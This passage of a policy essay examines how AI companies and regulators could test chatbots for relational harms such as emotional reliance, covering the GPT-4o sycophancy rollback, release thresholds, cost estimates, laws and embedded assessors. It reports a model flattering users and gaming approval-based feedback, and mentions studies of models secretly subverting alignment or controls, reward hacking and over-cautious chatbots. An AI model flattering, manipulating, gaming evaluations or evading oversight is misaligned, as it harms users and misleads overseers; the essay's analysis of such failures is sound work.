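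Splitting the money in proportion to expected harm would depend on invented numbers, even though it sounds fairer. If the company expects 1,000 deaths a year from an engineered pandemic and 100 from chatbots, its present ten-to-one split already gives both harms equal funding per expected death. If it instead counts healthy years of life lost, and expects 40,000 from the pandemic and 50,000 from chatbots, it would need to move about $10 million from biology to emotional reliance.

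A company could apply equal rigour to social and relational harms by setting a threshold and testing against it as carefully as it does for catastrophic risks, without demanding the same proof of safety. If it had to rule out harm, as OpenAI tries to do for biological weapons, every chatbot would fail, because no trial can rule out a small effect on loneliness.

Authority over release requires no extra staff, but it is of little use to a team that has no good test.

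### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

OpenAI's release of a sycophantic model in April 2025 shows which kind of equality matters most in practice. The company finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT on 25 April, ten days after it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health and make them rely on the model too much.

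Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It measured deception and hallucination (the invention of false facts) too, but used those measurements more to track progress than to block a release. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old version.

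The automated results were good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for it. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update.

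The fault probably helped produce those numbers. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It first explained, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI then used the same kind of feedback to judge the result in its A/B test. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of giving better answers. Such a model will do well in any test that measures users' approval.

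OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's instructions that night and restored the earlier version over roughly 24 hours from Monday. Defenders of the narrow frameworks could fairly cite this as a harm that a company corrected quickly, but flattery shows up within a single conversation. If the update had instead made people slightly more dependent over six months, nobody would have detected it that quickly.

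OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating personality, reliability, deception and hallucination problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

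OpenAI already employed testers who sensed a problem and researchers who studied reliance, so a bigger budget would not obviously have prevented the release. The company lacked a test with a failing score and a rule for what to do when testers and user ratings disagreed. Equal rigour and equal authority would have addressed both gaps more directly than equal spending. This conclusion relies on OpenAI's own account, which omits how many testers had doubts and how strongly they expressed them.

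### What companies do outside their frameworks

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety testing. It described a five-step process for these subjects: define the problem, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, retrain the model or change the product, and keep measuring. The steps do not include deciding whether to release the model.

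The emotional reliance test uses difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models had handled similar ones badly. An AI grader checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the 15 August version of GPT‑5 passed 50.7% of the time and the 3 October update passed 97.6%.

OpenAI gave no pass mark. The same update scored only 70.6% on threatening harassment, and its score on extremism fell slightly, from 93.3% to 92.5%. OpenAI released the update anyway, so it evidently had neither a single pass mark above 71% nor a strict rule against falling scores. It may have separate, unpublished limits for each category.

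System cards still report the subject in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT‑5.6 Sol on safety evaluations of difficult conversations. Astra also improved on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18, for whom OpenAI has stricter rules. For example, the model should not take part in romantic role play with a teenager or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI writes that it tests the model without outer safeguards to make sure it meets "our safety bar", but it doesn't define the bar. By contrast, it calls some of its alignment tests "blocking" because Astra had to pass them before OpenAI made it widely available to its own staff.

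OpenAI has also connected mental health with the job of running its framework. In December 2025, it advertised for a Head of Preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that user mental health was among the harms the new executive would work to reduce. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* reports that Altman wrote that the company had seen "a preview" of AI's effect on mental health that year. But the job listing concerned capabilities that create new risks of "severe harm", and emotional reliance doesn't fit well within OpenAI's definition of that term. Unless the definition changes, the executive can study mental health but can't use the framework to stop a release because of it.

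Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) complements the company's policy on catastrophic risk with a broader approach that covers physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, as well as harm to people's autonomy. According to the document, staff consider factors such as how likely each harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, how much AI contributes to it and whether anyone can reduce it.

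The divorced man who stopped ringing his friends would clearly count under this approach, because it includes psychological harm and doesn't exclude slow harms. But Anthropic sets no level of psychological harm at which it must delay a model. The examples it gives are of other decisions, such as stricter enforcement when Claude operates a computer, and training that reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unnecessary refusals by 45%. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes Anthropic using the approach to develop its usage policy.

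| Measure | Covers emotional reliance? | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Yes, at published thresholds |
| OpenAI's behaviour review, promised in May 2025 | Partly, through personality and sycophancy | Yes, but with no published threshold |
| OpenAI's baseline safety tests | Yes | OpenAI has published no pass mark |
| OpenAI's Head of Preparedness | Mental health is a stated concern | Only through the framework, as far as OpenAI has said |
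| Anthropic's approach to broader harms | Yes, as psychological harm or loss of autonomy | Anthropic has published no rule for this |

OpenAI's promise of May 2025 comes closest to equal authority, though outsiders have no way to check whether it has ever blocked a launch.

### A worked category for emotional reliance

The category below is an illustration, not any company's policy. It follows the structure of OpenAI's biological category but assumes that nobody intends harm.

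| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A person talks to a chatbot most days. The chatbot encourages an exclusive bond or discourages contact with others. Over months, the person sees less of friends and family and copes less well with daily life. |
| Indicator | The share of long simulated conversations in which the chatbot encourages an exclusive bond or discourages human contact |
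| Threshold | Hold the release if the share is above 2%, or if the tests can't rule out a rise of 0.5 percentage points over the current version |
| Tests before release | Run 20,000 conversations with each version, using the real product with memory switched on. Clinicians check 500 replies from each version. |
| Human trial | Once a year, randomly assign 3,500 existing daily users to the new or current version for four weeks. Measure loneliness and time with other people. |
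| Safeguards | Retrain the model, change its instructions or memory, or restrict companion-like features, then repeat the tests |
| Trigger after release | Give the new version to 1.1 million people first and compare them with as many on the old one. Go back if signs of heightened attachment rise by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165% of users a week. |
| Who decides | A panel that includes clinicians, and nobody responsible for growth, makes a recommendation. Company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. |

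Comparing each update with the current version lets a company act without first deciding how much loneliness is acceptable. The 2% limit prevents a slow decline, in which ten updates could each be 0.2 points worse than the last, usually pass that comparison, and leave the chatbot 2 points worse overall. Where to set the limit is a judgement, as is OpenAI's choice of thousands of deaths as the threshold in its own framework.

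Long conversations matter because OpenAI has found that its safeguards can weaken over them. It promised to work on this problem in *Helping people when they need it most*. Memory also matters because it sometimes made sycophancy worse, according to the GPT‑4o post-mortem. The rules would apply to every update that changes a chatbot's personality, voice or memory, not only to new models.

This category might not have stopped the GPT‑4o update. A chatbot can flatter users and validate their anger without discouraging them from seeing friends, so a company would need a separate indicator and threshold for sycophancy.

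The panel would have the same standing as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Leaders could overrule it, but they would have to record their reasons, and they couldn't use high user ratings as evidence that the model was safe.

### Staff, time and cost

Companies don't publish the cost of this kind of work, so the estimate below combines the scale of published studies with assumed prices. It assumes six launches a year, because OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT during its first year.

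| Item | Assumptions | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 8 people at $500,000 each, slightly less than the Head of Preparedness's salary | $4,000,000 |
| Writing the tests | 1,215 conversations with 3 experts each, as in MentalHealthBench; 1 hour per expert at $200 | $729,000 |
| Clinicians' checks | 1,000 replies per launch, 2 clinicians per reply, 15 minutes each at $200 an hour | $600,000 |
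| Simulated conversations | 40,000 per launch at $1 each | $240,000 |
| Human trial | 3,500 people at $130 each, including recruitment, and $300,000 for outside researchers | $755,000 |
| Monitoring after release | 2.2 million people for 4 weeks per launch, 50 messages a week each, at 5 cents per 1,000 messages | $132,000 |
| Total | | $6,456,000 |

The price of a simulated conversation is based on about 20 messages, the average in Transluce's simulations. The models reread the conversation before each new message, and an AI judge reads it too. That might come to 150,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At $5 per million tokens, the conversation would cost 75 cents, rounded up to $1 in the table.

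Staff account for more than 60% of the total cost, so the number of staff affects it most. With 20 people instead of eight, the programme would cost about $12.5 million. If simulated conversations cost ten times as much as assumed, the programme would cost about $8.6 million. The estimate leaves out equity, office costs and the computing needed to retrain a model that fails.

Writing and checking the tests might take six months. After that, the simulations and clinicians' checks could probably fit into the last two weeks before a launch, alongside other tests. The yearly trial would take four weeks, plus time to recruit participants, and the company would release each new version to a small share of users for the first four weeks.

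Delaying a release could cost far more than the testing. If a new version would bring in an extra $50 million a week (an invented figure), a four-week delay would cost $200 million, about 30 times the programme's annual cost. Equal authority over release needs few extra staff, but it may still be the most expensive kind of equality and the one executives have most reason to resist.

### Objections to the category

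People who worry most about catastrophe could object that the category would distract a company from more dangerous problems. Spending a few million dollars on it is unlikely to do that, but executives' attention is limited. In August 2026, OpenAI's leaders had to deal with the Hugging Face breach and the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level. An argument about a chatbot's warmth would have been unwelcome then. A separate panel would reduce the problem because leaders would only need to spend time on failed tests and disputed cases.

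False alarms would also waste attention, but large tests make them rare. Suppose the old and new versions each discourage human contact in 1% of conversations. With 20,000 independent conversations per version, the new one would pass the comparison about 99.9% of the time. With 10,000, it would pass about 94% of the time, so a company with six launches a year would have roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm that year. Conversations with the same simulated user resemble one another, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher.

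Another objection is that developers would train models to pass the test without making them much safer. OpenAI's figures give some reason for concern. Between the August and October versions of GPT‑5, bad replies on the emotional reliance test fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of 95%. OpenAI estimates that they fell by about 80% in real use. The two figures cover different conversations, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI trained for the test. Part of the improvement may also come from how OpenAI chose the test conversations, since almost any different model will look better if they are ones the old model handled badly.

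Outside experts could write a new secret set of conversations every year, and the company could compare the scores with what happens after release. It should also publish results for each kind of user, because an average can hide a serious weakness. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) shows how this happens in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI. Of the 332 mental health conversations, 26.8% were about postpartum depression and only 0.9% (about three) were about psychosis, so a model could fail all three with almost no effect on its average.

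Some adults will think the category is paternalistic. A person may reasonably prefer a chatbot to the company of others, and according to CNA, OpenAI's revised Model Spec directs models to help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. The category is compatible with this because it restricts only the chatbot's behavior, so the elderly widow could still talk to it every evening. OpenAI already tells its models not to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

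A harder case is an adult who asks the chatbot to play a jealous partner in a story. A company could exempt fiction that adults clearly request while keeping stricter rules for teenagers. It should also test for excessive caution, such as a chatbot that keeps telling a contented user to see a therapist. OpenAI similarly checked whether a feature that carries safety information from one conversation to the next made ordinary chats worse, and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences.

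Users could help decide where to draw the line. For MentalHealthBench, OpenAI consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional or mental health support, but only about non-acute conversations. Diario TI reports the conclusion that their views complement clinical guidance but can't replace it. That makes sense for a suicidal crisis, but emotional reliance is partly a question of how a person wants to live, and clinicians have less authority over that.

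The commercial objection is the hardest to answer. City AM's *ChatGPT* notes that the qualities that make ChatGPT engaging, including its empathy and willingness to mirror the user, may also create risks. A safeguard against emotional reliance may reduce how much the most loyal customers use the product, whereas a biological safeguard inconveniences very few customers. Setting a threshold in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away, and a panel without growth targets has less reason to make excuses for it. But company executives still approve the threshold and can set it so high that no model fails.

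### Inside the framework or beside it

A company could add the category to its existing framework or write a separate policy with the same force. Adding it to the framework would immediately bring emotional reliance under an established procedure and board oversight. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also commits the company to publishing its findings with each frontier model release, so its findings on emotional reliance would be public.

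But the framework is a poor fit in other ways. OpenAI would have to weaken its requirement that harms be immediate or irremediable, which might bring many other risks under the framework. The framework is also designed for powerful new models. According to the sycophancy post-mortem, OpenAI checks for frontier risks when a model may be at the frontier, whereas the GPT‑4o update changed the personality of a model people had used for almost a year. A company that waited for its next frontier model to test for relational harm could miss the updates that matter most.

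A separate policy could cover those updates and define serious harm in its own way. Companies already run policies side by side. OpenAI has had two frameworks with different definitions of catastrophic risk since May 2026. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy and also a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists harmful manipulation among the risks that the compliance framework covers, with tiers for evaluating models.

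A separate policy risks being weaker, like Anthropic's approach to broader harms, which does not commit the company to any particular action when a test goes badly. To have equal force, it would need a published threshold and a rule that a model that fails cannot launch unless the company's leaders overrule the panel and publish their reasons.

A separate policy with those terms is probably the better choice for emotional reliance, because it can cover small updates without changing how the company handles biological weapons. A place inside the framework wouldn't be permanent either, since OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

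## What laws and independent evaluators could add

A company that writes its own policy on emotional reliance can also weaken it, especially if test results embarrass the company or testing delays a profitable launch. Laws can require testing, and outside evaluators can run some tests without the company's approval. Legal duties probably influence developers a good deal, judging by what developers told Reuel and colleagues about their priorities. But the main American laws on companion chatbots require warnings and crisis procedures, not tests of how a chatbot affects its users.

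### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers these risks. The independent experts who led the drafting expected that part to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

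Before putting a model on the European market, every company that signs must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. For each risk, it must also define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The code defines harmful manipulation in much the same words as OpenAI's framework, but it also mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The definition might apply if a company deliberately trained a chatbot to talk millions of users out of logging off, but it fits unintended dependence as poorly as OpenAI's does.

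OpenAI's published framework for complying with the code sets no tiers for manipulation. This appears to fall short of the code, which lets companies use criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the four it specifies. But companies give the EU's AI Office an unredacted framework and may publish only a summary, so OpenAI could have set tiers that outsiders haven't seen.

Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must consider examples such as public mental health, non-discrimination and privacy. A company therefore can't ignore emotional reliance or biased hiring when it first lists possible risks.

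It can still drop them at the next step. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could meet the last two conditions, but emotional reliance may not meet the first, because older and weaker chatbots can also encourage dependence. In the test with the fictional user "Lee", GPT‑4o behaved much worse than the newer GPT‑5.2 Instant. The experts who led the drafting want the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. That would make it easier to leave relational harm out.

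If a company did classify harm to mental health as a systemic risk, the code would require much of what critics want. The company would have to give the people responsible for the risk suitable staff, money, information and computing power. It would also have to give evaluators enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Qualified outsiders would normally have to test the model too. If the company planned a change to the model's behaviour that would undermine the case for releasing it, the company would have to complete a new assessment before launching the change. This requirement could cover an update like the one that made GPT‑4o sycophantic.

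The rules on serious incidents, as they stand, address relational harm better. A company must report a death to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days. This applies even if the model contributed only indirectly, or if the company only suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that it contributed. If a model contributed to sixty suicides in different cities, the company would have to report them all, although they would not count as one catastrophe under the "single incident" wording in OpenAI's framework.

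The AI Office doesn't have to publish these reports, and a company can report only the cases it learns of. Enforcement also depends on having enough people to read the reports. When the final code came out in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. The AI Act does let the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

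### Laws on companion chatbots

California and New York regulate companion chatbots directly, whatever the size of the underlying model. California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires a company to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The company must also have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to a crisis service, and publish the details. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

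From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services. A low count could mean that few users were in crisis or that the chatbot missed most of them. To tell the difference, the office would need to know how often the chatbot makes a referral when it should, which a test before release could measure. People injured because a company broke the law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

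New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and a notice that the user is not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though it need not appear at the start more than once a day, and must be repeated at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A full year of maximum penalties would total about $5.5 million, less than the $6.5 million estimated earlier for a yearly programme of testing for emotional reliance.

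These measures are best suited to a crisis or one very long session. If the divorced man talked to his chatbot for 90 minutes every evening, he would never reach New York's three-hour reminder. He already knows the chatbot is a machine, so the notice at the start probably wouldn't change much either.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots before and after release, especially on children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement. The agency can demand this information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could show which companies test for dependence, but the inquiry doesn't require any company to start testing.

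China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, address dependence directly. Under the draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025, providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in if a user showed signs of addiction. Users would see a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have to carry out a security assessment when they launched human-like features, or when they passed one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The final rules may differ in some details.

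The Chinese approach is closest to evaluating relational harm, but it puts users' privacy at risk. To judge whether someone is dependent, a company has to analyse private conversations about loneliness, love and illness, and a government with few limits on surveillance may be able to obtain the results.

| Measure | Tests before release | Reports afterwards | Product features |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes for the four named risks; for mental health or discrimination, only if the company finds a systemic risk | Deaths and serious harm, including mental harm | The company chooses its safeguards |
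| California, SB 243 | No | Yearly number of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | AI notices, crisis procedures, protections for minors |
| New York | No | No | AI notices, crisis procedures |
| FTC inquiry | No, but companies must describe any tests | Answers to the agency's questions | No |
| China, draft of December 2025 | Security assessment for new human-like features | Further assessment as the service grows | Reminders, action on dependence |

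### A field of psychosocial evaluation

Even if a law required tests, someone would have to design good ones. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that spent years working on the harms of social media, wants to build a field of psychosocial evaluation that is independent of AI developers and studies how AI affects people's minds and relationships. It believes strong evidence about social media arrived only after a generation had grown up with the products, and that AI is spreading faster.

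According to the Center, researchers don't agree on what to measure, their tools are new and mostly unvalidated, and they lack shared data and methods. As a result, most teams write their own definitions and scoring rules. One team might count a chatbot as encouraging dependence when it asks a user to stay, and another only when it criticises the user's friends. Their results could differ even if they tested the same model.

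Limited access makes the problem worse. The Center thinks companies almost certainly study incidents and user welfare, but the companies don't publish their data or detailed methods. Some companion services, such as Character.AI, don't give researchers an API. Evaluators therefore tend to study what they can access, which may not be what harms people most.

The plan is to agree on which effects matter, build shared tools and data, and get the findings to people who can act on them. The Center is starting with a small steering group that will map the field and may work on access to data. It is also building its own test to learn where the difficulties are. It hopes that public rankings will make companies compete to support human relationships, as they already compete on coding.

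Competition of this kind could work, because companies can advertise good scores and journalists can report bad ones. It could also reward the wrong behaviour. If a ranking gave points whenever a chatbot suggested calling a friend, a company could train its chatbot to say so in every conversation, even to an elderly widow who has no neighbours she likes. A ranking also needs to work across cultures, because Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries in their manipulation studies.

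The plan includes no cost estimate or source of funding, and it gives evaluators no power to demand anything from companies. The field would need help from governments to get both the funding and the authority.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute already studies both the persuasive power that Hackenburg and colleagues measured and the emotional use of AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a survey of about 2,000 people in the UK. A third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. A company has little reason to publish such figures about its own customers, and even less about its competitors'.

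Government support can change with politics, though. The institute began with a broad remit, but in February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It has continued to study emotional use. It also can't stop a company from releasing a model that does badly in its tests.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

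An outside evaluator who works inside a company can see evidence that other outsiders cannot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced such agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after the Hugging Face attack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

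| Assessor | What it will examine | Possible link to relational harm |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against attempts to align or control them, and whether OpenAI would notice | None stated |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None stated |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Could help explain why a model flatters users |
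| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Manipulation of users, if OpenAI's tests cover it |

No assessor's published remit mentions emotional reliance, delusion or discrimination. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models subvert their own alignment or controls. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Relational harm mostly happens later, when the public uses the product.

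Transluce is the most likely to find something relevant. It has already simulated tens of thousands of conversations with distressed users, and it can run some of its own tests on the models OpenAI makes available, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its six-week pilot inside OpenAI began in early December. The two organizations also plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which should include information on how test results affect release decisions. If that assessment included tests of emotional reliance, it could show whether a bad result has ever delayed a launch.

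The terms give the assessors some independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace and equipment. Transluce controls the text of its report and will publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions of non-public information, and has barred Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full findings.

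Critics don't think this amounts to employee-like access, and Transluce agrees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two appear to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

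Access to staff would be especially useful for assessing relational harm. An assessor who saw only the test results before the GPT‑4o release would have missed the testers' doubts. thezvi also notes that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, including its promise to treat personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch.

The programme shows what can persuade a company to accept outside scrutiny. OpenAI agreed to it after a highly public incident, government pressure and a similar pledge by Anthropic. Families' lawsuits over suicides have not yet led to an equivalent programme for relational harm.

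### Access to conversations

Researchers need long conversations from real users, and companies hold almost all of them. A law could require large chatbot companies to let approved researchers query the data without copying it. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent because it gives vetted researchers access to some data from very large online platforms.

For questions about how common a harm is, researchers don't need to read anyone's messages. The company can run the count itself and add a small random error before releasing it, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. This method is called differential privacy. With one common version, the chance that the error exceeds a number *t* is

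e^(−εt)

where ε sets the strength of the protection and a smaller value protects people more. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users show signs of heightened attachment. With a fairly strict ε of 0.1, the error will be 30 or less about 95% of the time, so the researchers will usually get a figure between 1,470 and 1,530. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of a chatbot. But the same error would make a count of ten users in a small town useless, which is how the method protects them. Each further question also weakens the protection, so the company has to limit how many it answers.

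Researchers have to read conversations to see how a delusion developed, because totals can't show it. Removing names isn't enough to protect privacy, since a man's account of his divorce, job and illness may identify him to anyone who knows him. This is the best reason to refuse outsiders general access to conversations. Researchers could ask users for permission, but someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him is unlikely to give it, so the sample would miss some of the people the study most needs. A reasonable rule would give researchers privacy-protected totals for all users and full conversations only from those who agree.

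### Legal protection for testers

Outsiders can learn a lot by using a product the way customers do. Common Sense Media's testers, for example, posed as teenagers. But such testing may break a company's terms of use, and the company could close the testers' accounts or threaten to sue. A legal safe harbour would protect testers who act in good faith.

The EU code contains a limited version of this protection. Companies that sign must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, and they may not retaliate legally or technically against them for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must not misuse confidential user data, disrupt the service, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The protection covers evaluators the company has selected to study systemic risks, so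 it wouldn't clearly help a children's charity that opened accounts on its own.

A broader safe harbour could protect people who only claim to be researchers. Someone who wanted instructions for suicide or a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards, and the company might hesitate to close his account. This is a serious problem for tests that try to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, but a smaller one for tests of relational harm, where the tester usually plays an ordinary lonely user. Lawmakers could at first protect only tests of relational harm, and require testers to register their plans in advance.

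### A standard report

When one company reports a 97% pass rate and another reports "improvement", nobody can tell which chatbot is safer. A standard template would make companies report the same facts: which version they tested, whether they used the real product or only the API, how long the conversations were, who scored them, what counted as a failure, and whether any result delayed the release. Reuel and colleagues call for policies that require developers to be transparent and for shared infrastructure that brings outside evaluations together. They note that model and system cards have become common but their contents vary widely, so a voluntary template might not achieve much.

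Outside evaluators can use templates too. Transluce plans to use AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Readers will then be able to compare its access with that of other evaluators.

A template may lead companies to focus on filling it in. A company could test on an easy set of conversations, report every required detail and still learn nothing about its users. An independent body would therefore need to set at least some of the tests and change them regularly.

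The other problem is cost. By the earlier estimate, the testing programme would cost about $6.5 million a year, which is less than one cent per user for a chatbot with 800 million users but $65 per user for one with 100,000. A small company couldn't afford it. The EU code reduces some duties for smaller firms, and its main obligations apply only to the most advanced models. But a small companion app can build on someone else's model and still encourage strong attachments in its users. Basing the duties on how many people use a product and how it is designed would be fairer. A small app could run a cheap shared test, while a large company would also have to run trials with people.

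### Public funding

Nobody has a strong commercial reason to pay for the large, year-long trial that could show whether chatbots cause depression. A trial able to detect a 10% increase in depression would need about 106,000 people in total. Assuming a cost of $300 per person, it would cost about $32 million. That is a large grant for a university but a modest one for a national research programme, and the results would be useful to every company and regulator.

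A year-long trial might produce results about a chatbot that no longer exists. This weakens the case for testing one model, but not the case for studying features that many models share, such as memory or a warm voice. Taxpayers might also object to paying for research into whether a profitable product is harmful. Governments could charge large AI companies a fee to fund these studies and let an independent research council choose the projects.

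### Counting injuries that add up

Lawmakers could also change what counts as severe harm. California's SB 53 and similar laws on frontier AI focus on catastrophes. A new definition could cover cases where one product materially contributes to more than a set number of deaths and serious injuries within a year, even if they occur in separate incidents. This would prevent a company from leaving a harm out of its framework just because the victims lived in different places.

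Deciding which injuries to count would be very hard. At the suicide rate assumed earlier, about 20,000 of a chatbot's 200 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A popular but harmless chatbot could therefore cross a threshold of 50 deaths, and a dangerous one with few users might never reach it.

A law that counted every lost job or weakened friendship would face the practical problems that led Fearnley and colleagues to leave out systemic harms. Deaths, suicide attempts and first psychotic episodes are much easier to define, but their causes are hard to establish.

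A cumulative threshold would therefore work better as a reason to investigate a product than as a reason to ban it. For example, a company with 50 suspected cases in a year could be required to open its records to independent researchers, adopt a release test for the behaviour involved, and compare the rate of harm across versions of the product. A smaller product could face the same duty if its rate of suspected cases was unusually high. The EU's incident reports could supply many of the cases, since companies must already report deaths and serious mental harm on reasonable suspicion.
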